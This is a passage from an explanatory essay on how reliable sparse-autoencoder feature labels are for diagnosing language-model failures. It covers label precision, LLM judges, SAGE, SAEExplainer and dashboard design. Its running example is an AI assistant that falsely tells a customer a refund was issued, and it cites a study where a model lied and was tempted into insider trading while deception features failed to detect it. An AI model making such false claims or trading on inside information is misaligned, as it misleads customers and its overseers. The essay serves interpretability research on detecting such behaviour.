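| False refund claims | 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| False refund claims, with angry customers | 20% | 90% | 45% | 33% |

The feature and its label are the same in all three rows. To know which row applies, the investigator would have to read a sample of other false refund claims and count the lies, without using the feature to identify them.

The same calculation works when the feature doesn't fire. In the middle row, the chance of deception then falls from 20% to under 3%, assuming the feature fires on 90% of lies. If it fires on only 10% of them, as the silent features in *The Secret Agenda* suggest is possible, the chance falls only to 19%.

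Several labels together can look like stronger evidence than they are. If the investigator's three features were all this accurate and made independent errors, three firings would raise the chance of deception from 1% to 98%. If all three respond to the same thing, the second and third add nothing, and the chance stays at 15%. In the refund conversation, two of the three fired on the same sentence from an angry customer.

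Figures of 90% and 5% are also generous compared with some real features. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features connected with five personality traits. For each trait, they used 500 pairs of sentences that described the same situation but gave opposite reactions, such as carefully organising a project or putting it off. They kept features that fired far more often on one side than on the other. They then reworded all the sentences and counted again, with these results for one selected feature per trait:

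| Trait | Sentences high in the trait (of 500) | Sentences low in the trait (of 500) | Chance that a firing means the trait, if 1% of texts show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 349 | 20 | 15% |
| Agreeableness | 224 | 64 | 3.4% |
| Extraversion | 446 | 148 | 3.0% |
| Neuroticism | 252 | 101 | 2.5% |
| Openness | 208 | 113 | 1.8% |

The last column is calculated from the counts with the same formula. It is only a rough guide, because the low-scoring sentences describe the opposite of the trait in otherwise similar words, and the features might fire less often on unrelated text. Still, even the best of the five only matches the invented deception feature, and the openness feature would provide very little evidence when it fired.

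### Letting a language model judge the features

An investigator with hundreds of features to check will probably ask a language model to do some of the work. Zhang and colleagues tested how reliable this is. They took 723 candidate features, turned each one up and down while the model answered questions, and checked whether the answers changed as expected for the trait. Three psychologists judged the features independently and then discussed their disagreements. The language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking judged the same features separately.

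| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Language model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The paper gives the overlap as 74.64%, which is the 103 shared features divided by the psychologists' 138. But an investigator who receives the language model's list needs to know what share of its 286 features the psychologists also accepted, which is only 36%. The language model still did much better than chance, since two random lists of these sizes would share about 55 features.

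The table gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.31 between the language model and the psychologists, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Before their discussion, the psychologists' agreement with one another was 0.74 on a similar scale. The psychologists could have been too strict as a group, but it seems more likely that the language model was too generous.

These judges were reading the model's answers, not labels written from top-activating examples, so the 36% doesn't measure how accurate labels are. It is more relevant to the step after labelling, when someone checks whether a feature does what they expect. The language model's prompt described the trait it was supposed to find, but the psychologists presumably knew the trait too, so knowing what to look for can't fully explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models are useful assistants here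 but that people still have to check the results. In their final procedure, a psychologist audits the language model's judgements and sends uncertain cases to a panel of three.

### Diagnoses that checked more than the label

Some investigators test what a label suggests. The research organisation Transluce has labelled every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its interface groups the most active neurons into clusters. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that these labels score as well as a human expert's on automated metrics, although high scores don't rule out serious errors.

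A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the organisation's founders, describes using the interface to fix a counting error. Asked "How many rs are in berry?", Llama said zero. The interface showed clusters related to currency and Indian cities, and "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. The commenter suppressed those neurons, and Llama correctly answered two. The commenter compares this with fixing another well-known mistake, in which models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

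The explanation is lovely, and the commenter went further than the refund investigator by changing the neurons and seeing the answer change too. But the comment mentions no control. Suppressing another group of active neurons might also have changed an unstable answer, and we don't know how often the model would have answered "two" without any suppression. The commenter had also been trying to debug letter counting with SAEs "for a while" before this worked, and a success after many attempts is weaker evidence than one on the first try.

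A few cheap tests would help a lot:

- Suppress the same number of equally active neurons with unrelated labels, many times over, and count how often the answer becomes two.
- Ask how many times "the letter r" appears in "berry". If the rupee explanation is right, the model should do better without touching any neurons.
- Ask about letters whose plurals aren't currencies, such as the "ls" in "hello". The rupee explanation doesn't predict errors there.

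The last two tests can be run without access to the model's activations. An investigator could apply the same tests to the 9.11 error by suppressing unrelated neurons and trying many other pairs of decimals.

Without a test like the first, an investigator who relies on when features fire can blame the more selective of two features even though the other has more effect on the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a feature that fired on 88% of sentences about conscientious reactions and 10% of sentences about the opposite kind. When they varied it from −5 to +5, the model gave nearly the same answer throughout, about staying calm and analysing the situation. Varying an extraversion feature with a weaker contrast, 93% against 26%, changed the answers from kind and respectful to lively and energetic.

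In *The Secret Agenda*, turning down a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" stopped Llama from mentioning bananas. The steering tool could therefore control some topics, which makes its failure on deception harder to dismiss. Turning down three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it also badly damaged the model's ability to write coherently. This is weak evidence about honesty, because a model that struggles to write coherently would also struggle to lie.

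The researchers had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, compared the average feature activations when it traded and when it refused, and found that the two groups were clearly separated in their plots. In the smaller of two models, the features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". The researchers took this as a sign that the SAE had captured ethical decision-making. But none of the four labels they list is about ethics, and the features may have differed only because one group of texts involved more trading. The researchers didn't test whether the pattern could predict what the model would do on new prompts.

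The most convincing diagnosis among these examples comes from an experiment by Lindsey and others on how a model writes rhymes, described in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025). The model's first line ended in "grab it" and its second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments that intervened on the model supported this.

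Much of the evidence for planning came from timing, because a feature for "rabbit" can't simply be responding to a word that hasn't appeared yet. The refund investigator had no such evidence, since the deception feature fired on the word "lied". The "rabbit" label also had to be precise. Peng and colleagues point out that if the feature had fired on all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether the model was planning a rhyme.

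### Labels as hypotheses

Peng and colleagues use this example in a broader defence of SAEs. They argue that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts but much less useful for acting on known ones. Other methods are usually better when the concept has already been chosen, as in detecting whether a text mentions dogs or steering a model to be less flattering. In one set of 113 detection tasks they cite, SAE features added no predictive power beyond the model's own activations. Such results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority.

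They say this is expected because an SAE only reconstructs the model's activations and can't contain more information than those activations do. But an investigator who trains a classifier to detect dogs can't learn from it that they should have been looking for cats. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without anyone having to think of them first, and labelling them takes little effort.

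Their other main example is a study of news headlines, in which researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the text, selected features that predicted how much engagement a headline got, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis that the researchers could test on the headlines, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, and people rated them as more helpful. However, the study examined headline engagement rather than a model's failures, and some of the same researchers also wrote the defence of SAEs, so the rhyming experiment is better evidence about diagnosis.

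The refund investigation began as a search for unknown concepts in the model, but it became a test for a known concept, deception, as soon as the investigator started looking for it. An investigator following Peng and colleagues would collect, say, 200 false refund claims and 200 true ones, and look for features that fire more often in one group. With 65,000 features and a 1% significance level, about 650 would pass by chance, so the investigator would need to check the best candidates on new conversations.

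Suppose the label "words in status fields" survives. It suggests that the assistant makes false claims when the status in the order record is "approved", which anyone can check by reading the records. The team could also change the wording to "return approved, refund not issued" and run the conversations again. If the share of false claims fell from 80% to 10%, the team would have found a cause it could fix, whether or not the label was quite right.

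"Deception" can also be a hypothesis if it makes a testable prediction. If the assistant lied, it should have been able to tell from the order record that no refund had gone out. The investigator could show it the same record many times in new conversations, with no customer to please, and ask whether the shop has issued the refund. If it usually says yes, it is misreading the record, and the mix-up is the better explanation. If it nearly always says no, the mix-up looks much less likely, and the investigator has a better reason to suspect a lie than the three labels gave.

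Peng and colleagues think later checks like these can catch unreliable features. For instance, a feature may miss many headlines about protests, but researchers can still test whether protest headlines get more clicks. These checks can't recover a hypothesis that nobody wrote down because the feature had no label, or because the label was so dull that the investigator skipped it.

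## Better labels and better ways to show them

Readers can overlook an important feature because its label is dull, or include the wrong feature in an explanation because its label is vivid. Most attempts to fix this change how language models write labels. Researchers have paid much less attention to how labels are displayed, although several changes to the display would be easier to make.

### Sentences that nearly fit

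An explainer normally sees no passages on which the feature doesn't fire, and the usual tests choose such passages at random, so an explainer can write a label that is too broad and the label can still pass. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead look for non-firing sentences that closely resemble the ones on which the feature fires. For the invented feature, which fires on corrected numbers, "take 200 mg of ibuprofen with water" would be one such sentence. With random non-firing passages, the label "medication dosages" scored about 100% on the feature's strongest firings. If every non-firing passage contained an ordinary dosage instead, a judge would accept them all as matching the label, and the score would fall to 50%.

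Ma and colleagues report that this kind of test exposed biases in existing labelling methods. The test is deliberately harsh, so its score doesn't estimate how well a label does on ordinary text, and it is more useful for choosing between two labels than for grading one. It also doesn't detect labels that are too narrow.

For features with several meanings, a structured label with separate components replaces the single phrase, and a tree-based explainer refines the label over several rounds. Both changes improved the labels in tests. The label for a unit that fires on both dog faces and cupcakes could then have a component for each.

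In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma and three co-authors later looked for counterexamples to a more ambitious kind of label. They took features that seemed to represent reasoning and searched for text without reasoning that activated them and text with reasoning that did not. Steering with the features barely changed benchmark results. They conclude that, in the settings they studied, such features can reflect simpler patterns that tend to accompany reasoning.

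### Several guesses instead of one

An explainer can also test its labels before reporting them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-5 propose four labels for each feature from its ten top-activating examples. For each label, GPT-5 writes a text that should make the feature fire, and *SAGE* runs it through the model under study. GPT-5 accepts the label if the feature fires strongly, revises it if the match is partial, and rejects it after repeated failures. If GPT-5 accepts more than one label, the final description lists them all.

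One feature in Qwen3-4B had a label about English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, had a label about locks in computer code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. SAGE found that the feature did not fire on text about somebody locking a door, and added this limit to the label.

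Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method on 120 features from three models, with both using GPT-5. Averaged over the twelve layers tested, generative accuracy was 0.30 for Neuronpedia and 0.59 for SAGE. This score measures how reliably new text written from a label makes the feature fire, which is close to label precision. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well a label predicts activations on held-out text, was 0.64 for Neuronpedia and only 0.71 for SAGE. The gain in predictive accuracy is the better guide to how much the labels improved, because SAGE keeps a label when text written from it makes the feature fire, and generative accuracy measures almost exactly that.

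On the invented feature, SAGE would quickly reject "medication dosages", since ordinary doses don't make the feature fire. With some luck, it would then try a text in which a nurse corrects 500 mg to 50 mg, and accept "corrected medication dosages". That label has 100% precision, but its recall is still 10% and its F1 only 0.18. All ten examples were prescriptions, so nothing would lead GPT-5 to try a text in which someone corrects a train time.

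### Training on activations

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use the same kind of feedback to train a model that writes labels:

1. They train a language model on Neuronpedia's labels, so that it can write a label when it receives only a feature's decoder direction.
2. This model writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features.
3. Another model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the target model reads them.
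4. They train the labelling model to prefer the highest-scoring candidate over a plausible one that scored lower, then go through steps 2 to 4 once more.

A candidate's score is the highest activation that the feature reaches on any of its four texts:

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a(t)$$

Here $e$ is the candidate label, $T_e$ is the set of texts written from it, and $a(t)$ is the feature's highest activation on text $t$. One success in four is therefore enough for a high score.

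SAEExplainer can correct labels that are far too broad. Neuronpedia labeled one feature in Gemma 2 9B "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written from that label, about an HTML button, did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label was about the programming language Dart, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records. GPT-5 labeled a feature in Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", and a text written from that label also produced an activation of zero. SAEExplainer's label was about film titles containing the word "Hates", and its text produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0.

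The new labels could still be too narrow. The text that activated the second feature lists three film titles, each containing "Hates", but it would also have activated a feature that fires on that word anywhere. Testing a sentence such as "My neighbour hates jazz" would help to settle this, but the training doesn't reward the labelling model for checking. The Dart label has a similar problem, because it mentions several pieces of Dart code and the test text contains all of them.

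He and colleagues tested 300 unseen features in each of six layers from three models. The first three rows below average their results over those layers, and the last comes from a separate test with people:

| Test | Neuronpedia's default labels | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text written from the label makes the feature fire strongly | 27.4% | 40.5% | 43.0% | 48.6% |
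| Text written from the label activates the feature more than unrelated text | 57.3% | 70.6% | 68.2% | 73.5% |
| A judge recognises text produced by turning the feature up (chance is 33%) | 59.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| A person picks which of two passages activates the feature (chance is 50%) | 62.0% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 87.3% |

The first two tests measure nearly the same thing as the training score. The team used different prompts to write the test texts, which stops the labelling model from exploiting patterns specific to one prompt. But a label that is too narrow would still score well. The third test is more independent because the training never rewarded a label for describing the feature's effect on output.

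The fourth test is the most useful for people who read labels. Three people saw a label without knowing which method had produced it, and chose between a passage that strongly activated the feature and a similar one that didn't. Better labels clearly helped them pick the right passage. But SAEExplainer beat Claude by only three features out of 50, and the test included no weak activations, where narrow labels go wrong.

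When He and colleagues raised the number of candidate labels per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the score for describing the output fell. They suggest that choosing labels for the highest activation narrows the labels' meaning.

In SAEVerbalizer, Meng and colleagues also label features from decoder directions, but without activation feedback. They train on 12,000 to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels, after a language model has removed the less reliable ones. They score new labels by how often a judge rates them as agreeing with Neuronpedia's. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, agreement was 52% to 56% for features sampled from across the dictionary. At layer 53 it was about 25%.

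Because this test rewards agreement with Neuronpedia's labels, it would count a label that corrected one of their mistakes as a failure. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct. The first stage of SAEExplainer also imitates Neuronpedia's labels, and it did worse than the later stages on every test. One round of activation feedback raised its score on the second test in the table by 20 points. The strongest argument for SAEVerbalizer is its efficiency. Once trained, it needs no corpus, so it could at least propose labels for features that never fire on one.

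### When a better label is longer

Accurate labels tend to be longer. For example, SAGE's description of the "can't" feature also covers punctuation, line breaks and "occasional spillover". Forty labels of eight words each take a minute or two to read. At 30 words each, they take about five minutes, and most people would start to skim.

Long labels can also produce false matches in keyword searches. SAGE's label for the code-locking feature includes a note that the feature doesn't respond to "Sherlock", so a search for Sherlock Holmes would wrongly return that feature. The judge model in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit also seemed to have trouble applying labels with many caveats.

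An accurate label isn't always longer. "The word 'can't'" is shorter than the label it would replace, and the correct label for the invented feature, "numbers that contradict an earlier number", has only six words. Length is mainly a problem for features that respond to several things. For those, a list of features could show only the main component of a structured label, and the feature's own page could show the rest.

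People can use fairly long labels when they have time. The published examples from SAEExplainer are often 10 to 25 words long, and its labels did best in the test with people. But those readers looked at one feature at a time and had a specific question to answer. Nobody appears to have tested whether longer labels help or hurt someone scanning a whole transcript.

### Changes to the dashboard

A dashboard can show where a short label fails without making the label itself any longer. Most of the ideas below are only proposals:

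| Change | What it could reveal | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Show examples from all activation levels | Off-label firing | Indirect: people can find patterns in weak examples |
| Print precision and recall beside the label | Both kinds of error | None found |
| List near neighbours and features with the same label | A label that doesn't single out its feature | None found |
| Show a random feature's examples under the same label | A label vague enough to fit anything | Indirect: people found patterns in random directions in BERT |
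| Hide the label until the reader has described the examples | A mismatch between the label and the reader's own description | None found |
| Print a score for how coherent the examples are | A feature with no clear pattern to label | People have taken the test, but not as dashboard readers |

Precision and recall would be easier to understand as plain counts than as percentages. The page for the invented feature could say "medication dosages: fits 2 of 20 random firings; fires on 1 of 20 passages that fit". The samples are so small that the first count is compatible with a recall anywhere from about 1% to 32%, but that count is still enough to stop a reader from treating the label as a summary of what the feature does.

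A list of neighbours would be most useful for common labels. In the hand-labelled features that McCann studied, the page for one "plural nouns" feature could link to 100 others. The list should also include features that fire on similar text under different labels, like the coffee features in Llama. Vague wording can make unrelated features look like neighbours. He and colleagues took the 10% of feature pairs whose directions were least alike and measured what share had labels among the most similar 10%. That share would be 10% if labels were unrelated to directions. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's.

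The random comparison takes almost no extra work. With it, a reader would see immediately that the GPT-2 label about "detailed and extensive information" is not very informative, because it would fit a random feature's examples about as well as its own. The same comparison works for a whole transcript. If the refund investigator's tool had also listed 40 labels from an ordinary conversation, the investigator could have seen how often three of them fit a story about lying.

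Hiding the label until readers have written down their own guess takes just as little effort. It wouldn't stop them from getting attached to that guess, but they would have it to compare with the label.

The last change needs a way to score a feature without a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose use an intruder test, in which a reader sees five passages and has to find the one that doesn't make the feature fire. They took the test themselves on 105 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% when the other passages came from the highest activation levels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that a language model can do most of the scoring, although both human readers were experts who had designed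 the test.

In a variation of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different activation level. Given four of the strongest passages and one of the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. Weak activations therefore often look different from strong ones, which supports showing examples from all levels, as Paulo and colleagues had already tried with explainer models.

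A feature can also pass an intruder test for a shallow reason. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the test on features from a model that predicts protein structure. Claude found the intruder 34.3% of the time. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3% of the time, so Claude may have been relying on little else.

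Jedryszek and Crook then had Claude describe the features separately, and checked the descriptions against protein databases. Claude named the right amino acid for all 17 features that had passed the intruder test. The databases supported its claims about context, such as a site that binds zinc, in 11 of the 16 cases they could test. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders that share the same amino acid, which would make the test harder in the same way as Ma's near-miss sentences. The equivalent for a coffee feature would be an intruder about a coffin.

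### Checking one feature

Checking every label carefully would take a lot of work, but an explanation of a model failure usually depends on only a few features, and a person can check those by hand.

The refund investigator's claim that the assistant soothed the customer depends on the feature labelled "comforting or reassuring someone", which fired on "worry" in "Don't worry, I've issued your refund." The checks below start with the cheapest, and their results are invented:

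1. Look at whose words the feature fired on, which takes seconds. This one fired on the assistant's reply. The deception feature would have failed here.
2. Cover the label, read twenty passages from all activation levels, and write a description. This takes about five minutes. The strongest passages all contain "don't worry", while weaker ones include "worried sick" and "a worrying rise in rents". The investigator writes "forms of the word 'worry'".
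3. Uncover the label and type in sentences on which the two descriptions disagree. This takes about ten minutes.

| Test sentence | Is it reassuring? | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Don't worry, your parcel will arrive tomorrow. | Yes | 7.2 |
| You're going to be fine, these things happen to everyone. | Yes | 0 |
| There's no need to panic, the doctor is on her way. | Yes | 0 |
| Economists worry that rents will rise again. | No | 6.5 |
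| The terrier loves to worry an old slipper. | No | 5.9 |
| Your parcel is late again. | No | 0 |

The investigator's description fits all six sentences. A single sentence that failed to activate the feature would be weak evidence, since features sometimes miss text that closely resembles their own examples. Under this description, the feature adds nothing to the explanation, because anyone could already see that the assistant had written "worry", so the investigator can stop after a quarter of an hour.

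If the feature had fired on all three reassuring sentences and none of the others, slower checks would have been worthwhile. For example, the investigator could have spent an hour measuring how often it fired on 50 replies in which the assistant really had issued the refund. If it had fired just as often on those, its firing would not have been evidence of lying.

The last check needs access to the model and might take a day. The investigator would replay the conversation many times with the feature turned off, and again with other equally active features turned off for comparison. If turning off the original feature changed "Don't worry" to "Good news" but left the false claim about the refund, the feature would have affected only the tone of the reply. The investigator would still have to explain the false claim.
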